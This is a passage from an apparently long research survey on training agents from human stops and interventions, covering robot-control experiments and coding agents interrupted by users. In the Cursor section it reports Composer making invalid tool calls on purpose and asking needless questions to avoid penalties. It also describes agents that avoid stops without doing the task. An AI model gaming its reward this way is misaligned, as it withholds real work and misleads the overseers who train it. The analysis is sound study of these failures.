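Results were similar in Half Cheetah and in Bipedal Walker, where a two-legged robot crosses uneven ground. The cheetah trained with RLIF bounced up and down while moving forward slowly, and the one trained with RIFT ran faster and more efficiently. As with the lander, avoiding stops didn't necessarily mean moving well. Ainsworth and colleagues had found that stops alone could improve how a similar cheetah ran, but their agents also received the task reward.

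Pronovost and colleagues then looked for priors that wouldn't help. The most revealing one was trained from scratch on the stop penalty alone. It landed about half the time, much like the imitating prior, but RIFT brought no meaningful benefit over RLIF with this prior. Competence alone therefore can't explain why the imitating prior helped. A policy that has learned only from stops contains no further information about where to go on the stop-free face, so staying close to it just preserves whatever choice it happened to make. With a randomly initialised prior, regularisation made the agent worse than RLIF. With ω = 100, the agent stayed close to its prior and didn't improve.

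These tests were favourable to the method in one respect, because the prior imitated the same expert that the overseer used to judge the agent, so both sources of information pointed towards the same goal. If the prior instead imitated drivers with a bad habit that the passenger tolerates, such as dawdling, the agent would keep the habit.

### Delayed stops

A real overseer takes time to react, so Pronovost and colleagues delayed each stop by a fixed number of steps. The table shows the share of successful landings, with 95% confidence intervals.

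| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% ± 16% | 99% ± 0% |
| 8 | 27% ± 25% | 100% ± 0% |
| 16 | 39% ± 20% | 99% ± 0% |
| 20 | 35% ± 27% | 99% ± 0% |
| 32 | 1% ± 2% | 99% ± 0% |
| 64 | 2% ± 3% | 99% ± 1% |

RLIF puts its penalty on the last step before a stop, so a delay moves the penalty away from the mistake. A lander in trouble may also hit the ground before the stop arrives, and then the agent gets no penalty. RIFT probably handles delays well because its prior already encodes roughly how to land, and even a badly placed penalty is enough to correct the remaining errors. Its scores are so close to 100% that the test couldn't have shown any further benefit from prompt stops.

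The simulator advances by a fiftieth of a second per step, so a delay of 64 steps lasts about 1.3 seconds, while the operator in the Sirius experiments needed about two seconds. This suggests that RLIF would gain almost nothing from a person watching the lander at normal speed.

### False and missed stops

Overseers also press the button for no good reason, or fail to press it when they should. Pronovost and colleagues simulated each error separately. They measured false stops by the chance that a good run of typical length includes at least one false stop, and missed stops by the chance, at each step, that the overseer misses a bad action.

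| Chance of error | RLIF, false stops | RIFT, false stops | RLIF, missed stops | RIFT, missed stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% ± 18% | 99% ± 0% | 66% ± 18% | 99% ± 0% |
| 0.4 | 58% ± 21% | 97% ± 1% | 58% ± 18% | 99% ± 1% |
| 0.8 | 47% ± 15% | 92% ± 2% | 31% ± 18% | 99% ± 0% |
| 0.9 | 67% ± 14% | 91% ± 3% | 45% ± 24% | 99% ± 1% |
| 0.98 | 43% ± 19% | 78% ± 7% | 34% ± 22% | 98% ± 1% |
| 0.99 | 59% ± 24% | 61% ± 17% | 20% ± 19% | 95% ± 2% |

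Missed stops do little damage to RIFT. An overseer who misses 90% of bad steps shrinks the average penalty from −1 to −0.1, but the penalty still falls on the bad steps. If a fast descent lasts 20 steps, this overseer also has 20 chances to notice it and will stop it 88% of the time.

A false stop ends the run, so the agent doesn't see the rest of it. If 99% of good runs contain a false stop and the risk is the same at every step, only a tenth of good runs get halfway and one in a hundred reaches the end, so the agent sees very few landings. Pronovost and colleagues' claim that RIFT remains significantly better than RLIF under extreme noise holds up to a noise level of 0.98, but at 0.99 the two scores are practically the same.

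False stops also break the assumption that some policy is never stopped. RIFT still landed in 92% of runs when 80% of good runs contained a false stop, so the method seems to tolerate much more noise than its theory allows.

In another test, the overseer objected to vertical speeds that the expert sometimes or always used. RIFT agents descended more slowly than either the expert or their prior, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt when the first failed. Agents trained with RLIF again avoided the ground. In some runs where the overseer watched only horizontal motion, RIFT agents crashed, which that overseer had no rule against.

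### Termination and truncation

When the overseer ends a run, the learning algorithm needs a rule for valuing the reward that would have followed. Truncation, as described earlier, still counts that reward. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a widely used software interface for reinforcement learning, contrasts truncation with termination, after which there is no further reward to earn. A racing driver should wear out the tyres by the tenth lap if the race ends there, but should save them if only the recording ends and the race continues.

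Confusing a time cut-off with a real ending can teach an agent the wrong behaviour even without an overseer. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trained agents in a grid world with two goals and cut off each run after a fixed time. Agents that treated the cut-off as a real ending didn't learn the route that was best without a time limit.

For a stop, the choice changes the number towards which the algorithm moves the Q-value of the last action:

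termination: −1

truncation: −1 + γV(s′)

Suppose the estimated future value V(s′) is 20 and γ is 0.99. The target is −1 with termination and 18.8 with truncation. The designer intended a penalty of 1 for the stop, but termination raises it to 20.8 by also removing the future value. This larger penalty overwhelms the balance that ω is supposed to set between stops and the prior policy. Termination also changes the rules of the environment, which the theory behind RIFT requires to stay the same.

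The strongest evidence is the run mentioned earlier, in which termination alone made the lander avoid stops at all costs, although the stop penalty was zero. Pronovost and colleagues explain that an agent can't collect any more reward once the episode has ended. But this would discourage stops only if the agent could expect positive future value, and under RIFT's objective it can't, because departures from the prior can only lower the total. With no penalty for stops, following the prior should score zero, the maximum, whether or not runs end early. The collapse therefore probably depends on how the learning algorithm calculated values, for example through its bonus for random actions. The result is a good reason to check for this failure, but other algorithms may react differently.

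Truncation has a weakness too, because if the overseer always stops the craft in a certain situation, the agent never observes what would have followed and has to guess V(s′) from other states. Termination may also describe a taxi driver's case more accurately, since the driver really loses the fare for the rest of the ride, as the TerMDP assumes.

### What a task reward would change

Luo and colleagues present RLIF's ability to learn without a task reward as an advantage. But when stops are uninformative, an agent without a task reward can avoid them and still fail at the task, as the lander does. If the designer has a trustworthy reward, the agent can use it to choose among the stop-free policies. A fare for each metre would put the taxi in the "gentle" corner, for a true reward of 1 per step instead of the 0.71 it got from its prior.

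Such a reward mainly has to be right about behaviour the overseer doesn't stop. An hourly wage isn't, because it pays the same for driving gently and for parking. Stops can correct other errors. For example, a fare of 1 per step for gentle driving and 1.5 for rough driving wrongly favours rough driving, but a penalty of 1 per stop more than cancels the difference if the overseer always stops rough driving. RIFT's objective can include a task reward, since its equivalence to residual Q-learning holds for any reward function.

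Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, trained a real robot hand with a reward for completing its task and a prior policy based on 15 to 30 demonstrations. The operator took over only if the hand was about to leave its workspace or drop the object. These interventions gave little information about the task, and a hand that stayed still would have avoided them all. But the trained hand did better than a similar learner that couldn't predict takeovers. It picked up and placed an object in 27 of 30 attempts, compared with 18 for the other learner. At the end of training on the drawer-opening task, it was under human control 1.8% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the other learner.

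Both learners had the task reward, so the comparison doesn't measure its effect. It does show that interventions can fall without the robot abandoning the task. Each result comes from a single training run with one operator, who knew which method was running.

Yin and colleagues also left the predicted takeovers out of the reward and used them only to nudge the choice of actions. They warn that adding the predictions to the reward could make the hand avoid harmless approaches to an object. The predictions reflect the operator's habits as well as real danger, and including them in the reward would let those habits affect the value of every earlier step.

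The lander experiments used no human subjects. Every stop came from a program, usually one that compared the agent's latest action with an expert's. By contrast, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) found in *Q-OIL* that people tend to step in when a robot's progress stalls.

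## When people decide to stop a robot

Every method so far relies on an assumption about when overseers act. Luo and colleagues assume in RLIF that people judge the robot's latest action. Tennenholtz and colleagues assume that dislikes add up over a ride, and Jeon and colleagues assume that people consider what is still to come. Different steps are to blame for a stop under each assumption, so a robot that learns under the wrong one may change the wrong behaviour. Most of the experiments couldn't reveal this problem because the program that supplied the stops followed the same assumption as the learner.

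### What eight supervisors reacted to

Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded how people intervene when supervising a robot. Eight participants who knew how to control robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three manipulation tasks. The arm was learning with HIL-SERL, and participants could take over with a 3D mouse at any time. They were in control for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps across the 24 runs.

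To judge each step, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used its value function, V*. Success earned a reward of 1 and everything else earned 0, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a state n steps from success is worth about 0.99ⁿ. They first calculated the ratio of the value of the robot's latest action to the value of the best action available. This ratio was almost the same just before a takeover as at other times. But progress, measured as the change in V* over several steps, was lower before takeovers for all eight participants.

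The first result is weaker than it looks because an action that merely wastes one step is still worth about 99% of the best one, which left the ratio little room to vary. The second may be partly circular. Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants intervened when they judged the robot's behaviour to be unsuccessful or its progress insufficient. If participants were also instructed to do this, the data would show stalled progress before takeovers regardless of when people would intervene on their own. Nothing in the simulation could get hurt, either, whereas a safety driver whose car swerves towards a cyclist won't wait to see whether progress stalls.

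### A model based on progress

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned their finding into a simulated supervisor, which takes over with probability

P(takeover at step t) = α if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise

Here k is the number of steps over which the supervisor judges progress, and δ is the threshold. The best fit to the human data was k = 9, δ = −0.158 and α ≈ 0.6.

Suppose the arm is 50 steps from success, so its state is worth 0.61. If all goes well, nine steps later it is 41 steps away and the value has risen by 0.06. If it gets stuck, the value doesn't change. If it knocks the object away and ends up 81 steps from success, the value falls by 0.16. Only this fall crosses the threshold. The fitted model therefore reacts more to setbacks than to the stalls that Teegavarapu and colleagues emphasise, although errors in the learned values may have shifted the threshold.

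The researchers tested three models on held-out human data. The random model took over as often as people did, but at arbitrary moments.

| Model | Predicted takeovers that were real | Real takeovers that the model predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Latest action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Progress is the best predictor of the three, but more than four in five of its predicted takeovers never happened.

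A simulated supervisor that gets individual moments wrong can still be useful, as long as it leads researchers to the same conclusions as human supervisors would about which learning algorithm is best. To check this, Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six algorithms on two of the tasks, for 48 runs in total. They ranked the algorithms by final success rate and repeated the comparison with each simulated supervisor. Of the three simulated supervisors, only the progress model reproduced the human ranking exactly.

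A random ordering of six algorithms would match perfectly only once in 720 times, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But this is a single ranking from four people. Two of the six algorithms were versions of the researchers' own method, and two others, HIL-SERL and RLIF, failed to learn in the time available, so their order relative to each other may mean little. The model's parameters also came from human data on the same tasks.

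### Built-up dissatisfaction or slow reactions

Progress over nine steps is the sum of nine one-step changes in value, so the progress model is a running total over a short window, in which good steps cancel out bad ones. This supports the general idea behind the TerMDP, especially its later versions, in which the overseer gradually forgets, but it does not support a total that never fades. It also contradicts RLIF's assumption that the latest action alone determines the chance of an intervention.

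However, slow reactions could produce the same data. If the arm grips an object badly and the person needs two seconds to respond, the arm will have made little progress before the takeover, even though the person was reacting to a single action. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by having the robot make one mistake and recover at once. A supervisor who reacts slowly to single actions would still take over, but one who judges progress would not. Under either explanation, a learner should not attribute a takeover entirely to the step just before it.

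A larger data set also suggests that people react to more than one feature of a robot's motion. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) analysed 7,435 episodes in which 120 people supervised a real robot arm that put shapes into holes. They trained a network that used seven features of the motion to predict whether and when a person would correct the arm, and it did better than a network given only a measure of the path's efficiency. They conclude that people's decisions depend on the history of the motion, but both networks saw the whole history, so the comparison mainly shows that several features matter.

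Leaving out the distance to the goal improved the predictions in most of the tests. This need not conflict with the finding about progress, because the distance at one moment differs from the change in distance over time. The path-efficiency feature is closer to measuring progress, and leaving it out made most of the predictions worse. Many participants also waited until the end of the movement to step in. The arm sometimes headed for the wrong hole, which may not have been obvious until it was nearly there.

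People can also intervene because of what they expect to happen. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) showed supervisors of a simulated car a line of dots marking its predicted positions over the next second. Supervisors took over if the line led to a crash. The algorithm then applied the objection to the next four predicted states, so it counted against steps that hadn't happened yet, as in the formula of Jeon and colleagues. After 10,000 steps, the car completed 76% of its test drives, compared with 46% for the best alternative. People controlled the car for 29% of the training. The right model of an overseer may therefore depend on what the designer shows them. Cai and colleagues assume that people always know and demonstrate the best correction.

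### The same failure, stopped at different moments

Even a correct model of the average overseer would leave a lot of variation in stopping times unexplained. Zhang and colleagues collected 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 different tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would intervene. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For the second operator, who was less consistent, the difference was 20 to 50 frames in 39% of cases and more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds, in 13%. At ten decisions per second, RLIF could therefore penalise steps 33 apart when the same person watches the same failure again.

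People also differ in how quickly they stop a robot. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people told a robot to stop when they saw it make a mistake. When the mistake came in the first step of the task, the average stop time was about 5 seconds, but individual times ranged from 2.4 to 12.7 seconds. People were faster on average when the robot's eyes displayed more information.

Experience also affects when people intervene. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people identical recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Each person could redirect it once per tunnel. Novices intervened earlier and relied on obvious signs, such as the robot standing still. More experienced people gave it time to free itself, and one intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds because it sometimes did so in that time.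 The novices' interventions did not lead the robot to cover significantly more ground than it did when left alone, and some interventions made it do worse. Only five participants were experts, but the pattern suggests that a learner should give less weight to a novice's early intervention than to an expert's late one.

Some supervisors hold back on purpose. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of interventions strongly affected how fast real robots learned. Under its rules for operators, someone who sees a severe deviation should let the robot keep exploring until time runs out, and should step in only after five failed episodes in a row. A learner that treated non-intervention as approval would wrongly conclude that the operator approved of the robot's behaviour in its worst episodes.

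Zhang and colleagues designed their method, GAINS, for inconsistent supervisors. Ordinary value learning estimates only the average return of each action. GAINS estimates the spread of possible returns and chooses actions by the average of the lower part of that spread. Suppose a fast push ends in success worth 10 in 70% of cases and in an intervention worth −1 in the other 30%, for an average of 6.7. A slower push always ends in success, but discounting lowers its return to 6.5. Ordinary value learning therefore chooses the fast push. If GAINS averages only the lowest 70% of outcomes, the fast push is worth 5.3, so it chooses the slow one.

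In the simulated tests, people chose when to intervene and a trained program supplied the corrections. When arranging boxes, GAINS succeeded in 94% of attempts, 44 percentage points more than RLIF. Without the cautious choice of actions, its success rate fell by 13.4% and it committed 28 more safety violations during training. On two real tasks, its success rate passed 90% within an hour. Zhang and colleagues didn't vary how inconsistent the supervisors were, so part of the gain may come from handling rare, large rewards better. GAINS avoids actions that sometimes lead to trouble, but it doesn't estimate how late a person tends to intervene.

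### Rewarding the correction

People's corrections were often poor in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, who measured each action by how many steps the robot would then need to succeed, relative to the best action. The average was 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for human demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than before. The person's action was better than the robot's own in 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant. These figures depend on a learned value function, which may be unreliable in the awkward situations where people step in.

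People also had their own strategies. A person might steer the gripper to the left side of an object when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right. A robot that copies such corrections may learn a mixture of the two strategies.

RLIF penalises the robot's last step before a takeover instead of having it copy the human. But if people take over after several steps without progress, the last step is probably no worse than the ones before it. The penalty also doesn't show the robot what to do instead, whereas a correction at least gives it something to try. Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, Q-OIL, therefore adds a small bonus to the reward for every step under human control. The bonus encourages the robot to explore similar actions, while the task reward determines whether it keeps them. As takeovers become rarer, they make up a smaller share of the data and the bonus matters less.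 The robot also copies the corrections directly, but with a low weight.

A bonus for corrections could teach the robot to get stuck in order to receive help. Suppose the bonus is 0.025 per step and a person stays in control for 20 steps. Discounted at 0.99, the bonuses add up to 0.46, almost half the reward for success. Ordinary value learning would pass this amount back to the steps before the takeover, where the robot was failing.

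Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two value estimates:

task estimate: target = task reward + γ · (task estimate of the next step)

optimistic estimate: target = task reward + bonus + γ · (task estimate of the next step)

The robot chooses its actions using the optimistic estimate. Both targets take future value from the task estimate, which never includes a bonus, so each corrected step gains 0.025 and the step before the takeover gains nothing. In a small grid world, a version with a single estimate spread the bonus over every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck. On the manipulation tasks, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single-estimate version failed when the bonus was large.

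Q-OIL did better than all the other methods when four people supervised it in simulation. On three real tasks with one supervisor, its success rates were 10% to 50% higher, with almost 30% less human effort. Teegavarapu and colleagues also used it to improve a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. A two-armed robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of 30 attempts, compared with 0% for a method identical except for the bonus. In a test with coffee beans, the success rates were 70% and 30%, but with ten attempts each, that difference could be due to chance. An overseer who can only press a stop button gives Q-OIL no corrections to reward, so only the findings about timing apply to such an overseer.

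### A stop model with fading memory

Baur and colleagues use a model of stops that combines built-up dissatisfaction with forgetting. For each step, they calculate the shortfall Δ, which is the value of the best available action minus the value of the action the agent took. The chance of a stop at step t, if none has happened yet, is

h_t = 1 − exp( −λ · [Δ_t + ρΔ_{t−1} + ρ²Δ_{t−2} + …] )

The number λ measures how strict the overseer is, and ρ, between 0 and 1, how slowly the overseer forgets.

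Suppose a taxi driver brakes hard at step 22, with a shortfall of 1, and otherwise drives perfectly. The passenger has λ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.8.

| Step | Remembered shortfall | Chance of a stop at this step | Chance that the passenger is still in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1.00 | 18% | 82% |
| 23 | 0.80 | 15% | 70% |
| 24 | 0.64 | 12% | 61% |
| 27 | 0.33 | 6% | 48% |
| 32 | 0.11 | 2% | 40% |
| 42 | 0.01 | 0.2% | 37% |

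If a passenger is still in the car at step 42, the braking has almost no further effect on whether they leave. If they get out at step 60, the driver should look for a more recent mistake. In the original TerMDP, the braking would still count in full.

As in the TerMDP, a ride without a stop provides evidence. The chance of completing this one is 0.37, but it would be 1 if the passenger didn't mind the braking at all. A complete ride therefore favours the view that the braking was harmless by 2.7 to one. Statisticians call such a record censored, because it shows only that the stop hadn't happened by the time the record ended. A longer ride would add almost nothing to this evidence, because the passenger has already forgotten the braking.

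Unlike the TerMDP, the formula assumes that a stop happens only after a mistake. If a passenger leaves because of a phone call, a learner that uses the formula will attribute the stop to a mistake in the driving.

Overseers can also make the opposite error and tolerate bad behaviour. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that people tend to avoid the emergency stop when restarting is slow and costly. A run without stops may then mean only that the overseer didn't think a problem was worth a restart. Baur and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which the overseer was 20 times less ready to stop the agent than the learner assumed. The scores of agents that learned from stops alone fell from 84 to 29 in one grid world and from 90 to 20 in another. When agents could also learn from three other types of feedback, their scores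 stayed at 90 or above.

Programs provided all the feedback in these experiments, and the simulated overseers kept only a tenth of their dissatisfaction from one step to the next (ρ = 0.1). If the shortfall is the same at every step, the remembered total never exceeds about 1.11 times the latest shortfall, compared with 10 times for ρ = 0.9. The formula can represent an overseer who loses patience over many steps, but the experiments tested one who reacts almost entirely to the current action.

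### Whether stops are enough

Kaufmann and colleagues advise using stops only to supplement other feedback. We can partly test this advice with the experiments by Baur and colleagues. The table uses their scale, from 0 (random) to 100 (close to optimal). A score can exceed 100 because the reference policy isn't perfect. "All four" means stops, demonstrations, comparisons and ratings together.

| Task | Stops alone | Demonstrations alone | Stops and demonstrations | All four |
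|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84.1 | 80.4 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 90.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with traps | 46.1 | 46.5 | 84.9 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum) | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 96.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 69.3 | 115.7 | 104.5 | 93.5 |

Just 64 stops, with no other feedback, were enough for the learner on Acrobot and CartPole, though most other types of feedback also did well there. On the grids, the learner had 256 stops and a single demonstration. When Baur and colleagues gave it 64 pieces of feedback of one type, stops scored 17, 15 and 42 on the three grids, while comparisons scored 59, 70 and 75. This fits Kaufmann and colleagues' point that each stop carries little information. Adding stops helped most on the grid with traps, but on Lunar Lander, demonstrations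 worked better without stops.

The learned rewards were less accurate than one would expect from the agents' scores. Baur and colleagues measured each one's distance from the true reward, where 0 means the two are equivalent for choosing a policy. The distance on the grid with a cliff was 0.59 for stops alone and 0.48 for all four types, even though the agent with all four behaved almost perfectly. A designer therefore has more reason for caution when trying to learn what the overseer dislikes than when seeking only good behaviour.

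Kaufmann and colleagues cite the pavement robot of Kahn and colleagues, which learned to navigate from interventions alone but could not avoid them by parking. The simulated overseers of Baur and colleagues also could not be avoided by parking, because they knew the true values exactly and reacted to any shortfall from the best action, including slowness. In the experiment by Pronovost and colleagues, the overseer who objected only to fast descents let the lander hover without objection.

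The advice to treat stops as a supplement therefore seems right for an overseer who presses the button only to prevent damage. It may be too strict for one who also ends runs that are making no progress. The participants in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues tended to intervene in such runs, so they would probably have stopped a lander that hovered. But their task was to train the robot, and they could take over just by moving the mouse. An operator who has to restart a machine after every stop has more reason to let it hover.

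## Coding agents interrupted by their users

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project largely by itself. It reads and edits files and runs commands, and each of these actions is a tool call. A turn begins with the user's message and lasts until the agent finishes or the user interrupts it, which the user can do at any time with a key press. The user usually types a new message after interrupting, unlike the silent taxi passenger.

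### How often users object

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected coding sessions from public GitHub projects. The developers had chosen to install Entire.io, which records their conversations with coding agents and links them to the code the developers save. By September 2026, the collection contained almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users, with 2 million tool calls.

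In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. In 45.7% of turns, they let the agent finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something was broken.

The second figure, almost half, is only a rough guide to how often the agent was wrong. A language model classified the messages, and its labels for whether a message was an objection matched human labels in 79 of 100 cases. Its instructions also defined a change of requirements as a correction. On the other hand, sessions in which the user threw away all the agent's work are often missing, because the tool doesn't upload them. The users were also early adopters, and 16% of the sessions came from Entire.io's own project.

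Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives similar figures from the company's own data. New users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let it run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users. Someone who approves every command in advance has less need to stop the agent later.

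The same behaviour can lead to more or fewer stops depending on how the user supervises. Suppose a user who is watching stops a harmful command half the time. If the user watches only a fifth of the time, the chance of a stop falls to 10%. The lack of a stop is then much weaker evidence of approval.

Anthropic also had its model Claude work out the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The last column of the table is an interpretation of these reasons, not part of Anthropic's data.

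| Reason for interrupting | Share | Was the agent at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| To provide missing context or corrections | 32% | Sometimes |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | Usually |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | No |
| The user wanted to do the next step | 7% | Probably not |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% | No |

The list covers only the common reasons, which add up to 68%. About a fifth of all interruptions fall into the last three rows, so a learner that treats every stop as a complaint would often penalise acceptable work.

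### What happened just before the stop

Some coding agents can write a plan before they change any code. Baumann and colleagues found that the tool call that ends this planning stage made up only 0.1% of all tool calls but was the last one before 14.7% of interruptions. They conclude that users often step in when the agent is about to carry out its plan.

These users are probably objecting to what the agent is about to do, as in Jeon and colleagues' formula. A method such as RLIF penalises the last step before a stop, so it would penalise the agent for finishing its plan. The agent might then learn to skip planning, and the user would lose the chance to object before the agent changes the code.

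Another recorded interruption is harder to interpret. A user asked the agent to update a README, the file that introduces a project to its readers. The agent started running installation commands in the shell, the program that executes typed commands, instead of editing the file. The user interrupted it. The stop could have meant several things:

- **Wrong action.** The user wanted a text edit and saw no reason to install anything.
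- **Unwanted side effect.** The user might have accepted some preparation, but didn't want new software on the computer.
- **Too slow.** The installation might have helped the agent check the README, but the user didn't want to wait.
- **Changed mind.** The user no longer wanted the README updated, or wanted something else first.

Anthropic's figures let us roughly estimate how likely some of these reasons are before we know what the user did next. If we treat all corrections as complaints about a wrong action and consider only the three reasons that appear in the table, the odds are 32 to 17 to 5, which makes a wrong action 59% likely, slowness 31% and a changed mind 9%.

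The user then repeated the original request word for word, so they are very unlikely to have changed their mind. The repetition also suggests that they thought the request was already clear. But the agent can't tell from the message or the stop whether it should avoid installing software in general or just shouldn't have done so here. Which reading is right affects what the agent should do the next time a task really requires an installation.

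### Why a changed mind should not count against the agent

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how agents that navigate websites handle new instructions partway through a task. They used a language model to rewrite 165 tasks so that the user's first request was incomplete, mistaken or too restrictive. A later message added a requirement, revised the request or withdrew a detail. By default, this message arrived 60% of the way through the agent's original run.

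The revisions show most clearly why the steps before an interruption don't deserve blame. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the six models, achieved the user's final goal in 89 of the 165 tasks when it received the revision, but in only 4 when it didn't, because it was working towards the wrong goal. A learner that penalised the steps before the revision would teach the agent not to follow the instructions it had been given.

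In one task, the user asked the agent to compare walking and driving times to a university. The agent opened the directions page, filled in a starting point and clicked "Go". The user then added a requirement by specifying a different starting point. The agent had made no mistake until then. But in a failed run, it left the old starting point in the form and reported the wrong comparison. A learner could fairly penalise that, because the user had already given the agent the new one.

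Zou and colleagues call these interruptions "informational", meaning that they add information without invalidating the progress so far. Their experiment measures how agents adapt. The argument about how training should assign blame follows from the setup, but the experiment doesn't test it. In a real session, the learner has to infer that the user has changed their mind, usually from the next message.

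People often discover what they want by watching the agent. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), participants reported that they often left out preferences, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent do something they didn't want. Penalties for stops caused by a change of mind would therefore fall more often on steps that show the user something useful. If users changed their minds at random moments, the penalties would instead be noise that affects all actions equally, like the false alarms in RLIF.

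### Training a critic on rare outcomes

An objection matters more for training if it predicts whether the user will keep the work. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, studied this with about 152,000 segments from real use of OpenHands, a coding agent. A segment runs from a user's request to the point where the agent declares the work finished. Most of a segment's code was 13 percentage points less likely to survive when users asked the agent to undo something than when they didn't. When users changed direction, it was only 1 point less likely to survive, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This supports treating a change of direction differently from a rejection.

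Code survival is the share of a segment's lines that remain in the final version. Suppose the agent writes 100 lines for one request and 50 for another, and the final version keeps 80 of the first and none of the second. The segments score 0.8 and 0. A learner given only the project's acceptance of the final version would credit both segments equally. Survival still doesn't identify which tool call was at fault, so the problem of assigning credit to each step from a verdict remains.

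The main difficulty is that only 4% of the segments have a survival score. To use the rest, Wang and colleagues defined 24 features that an observer can identify from the record, such as skipped tests, repeated failed actions and user frustration. A large language model labelled every segment with these features. The researchers then trained a smaller model, called a critic, to predict the features and, where known, the survival of the code. Because every segment has feature labels, the critic can learn from all of them.

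The critic distinguished surviving code from discarded code moderately well. Given one segment of each, it would score the surviving one higher 69% of the time. For a critic trained only on artificial benchmark tasks, the figure was 45%, slightly worse than guessing. On benchmark tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, the first critic chose a correct attempt from a set of eight 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice.

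Using the critic to train an agent helped much less. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model on segments that the critic rated highly, and the model solved 239 of 500 benchmark tasks instead of 233. That difference could easily be due to chance. Training on segments whose code had all survived raised the number to 252, so real outcomes seem more useful than the critic's predictions of them.

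### Training on what users say next

The Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen language models, used users' messages more directly. In *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a language model judged 535,737 rounds of conversation by the user's reactions. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of rounds were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Users rarely praised good work and usually moved on to the next request.

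The team's method, Span-KTO, treats everything the agent did in response to one request as a single span. For each span, it calculates

r = Σ [ log π(token) − log π_ref(token) ]

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, and the sum covers all the pieces of text, or tokens, in the span. If r is positive, the new model is more likely than the old one to produce this response. Training raises r for spans that users praised and lowers it for spans they criticised, relative to a running average. The model simply learns to imitate the neutral spans.

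Span-KTO solved 59.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 54.2% for ordinary imitation of all the data. On an internal benchmark, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. Leaving the criticised spans out of imitation lowered its average score over three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%. The criticised spans therefore contained many useful steps. Span-KTO still lowers the probability of the whole span, much as RLSF copies a verdict on a segment to each of its steps.

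The judging model also recorded whether each criticism was reasonable. If the agent followed its instructions and the user complained anyway, the model labelled the round negative and the criticism unreasonable. The second label could help distinguish users who changed their minds from agents that made mistakes, but the published training formula uses only the first.

### Avoiding negative reactions without doing better work

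Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on the reactions of live users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects user responses, turns them into rewards, updates the model and releases it. In a comparison run on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

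Composer also found two ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. One was to make invalid tool calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor at first discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer received no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. This was harder to spot because asking questions is often desirable. Suppose an edit has a 60% chance of earning 1 and a 40% chance of losing 2. Its expected reward is −0.2, while a question earns 0, so the model does better by asking, even if the request is clear. Jackson and colleagues report that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they hadn't noticed the change and adjusted the reward.

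This resembles the lander that avoided stops by never landing. Unlike the lander, Composer was also rewarded for useful work, but a flaw in that reward still favoured inaction. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed with real users than in a simulated test. In this case, however, the company's monitoring of the editing rate revealed the problem.

They expect feedback to become less frequent as agents work for hours without returning to the user. They also expect it to be clearer, because the user will be judging a finished result. But each reaction will then cover many more steps, which makes credit assignment harder.

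### Nobody has shown training on stops alone

None of these sources shows a coding agent trained on stops alone. Wang and colleagues use code survival and messages users write after the agent finishes. The Qwen Team relies on a model's interpretation of what users say. Jackson and colleagues mention edits and follow-up messages, but don't say whether interruptions contribute to Composer's reward.

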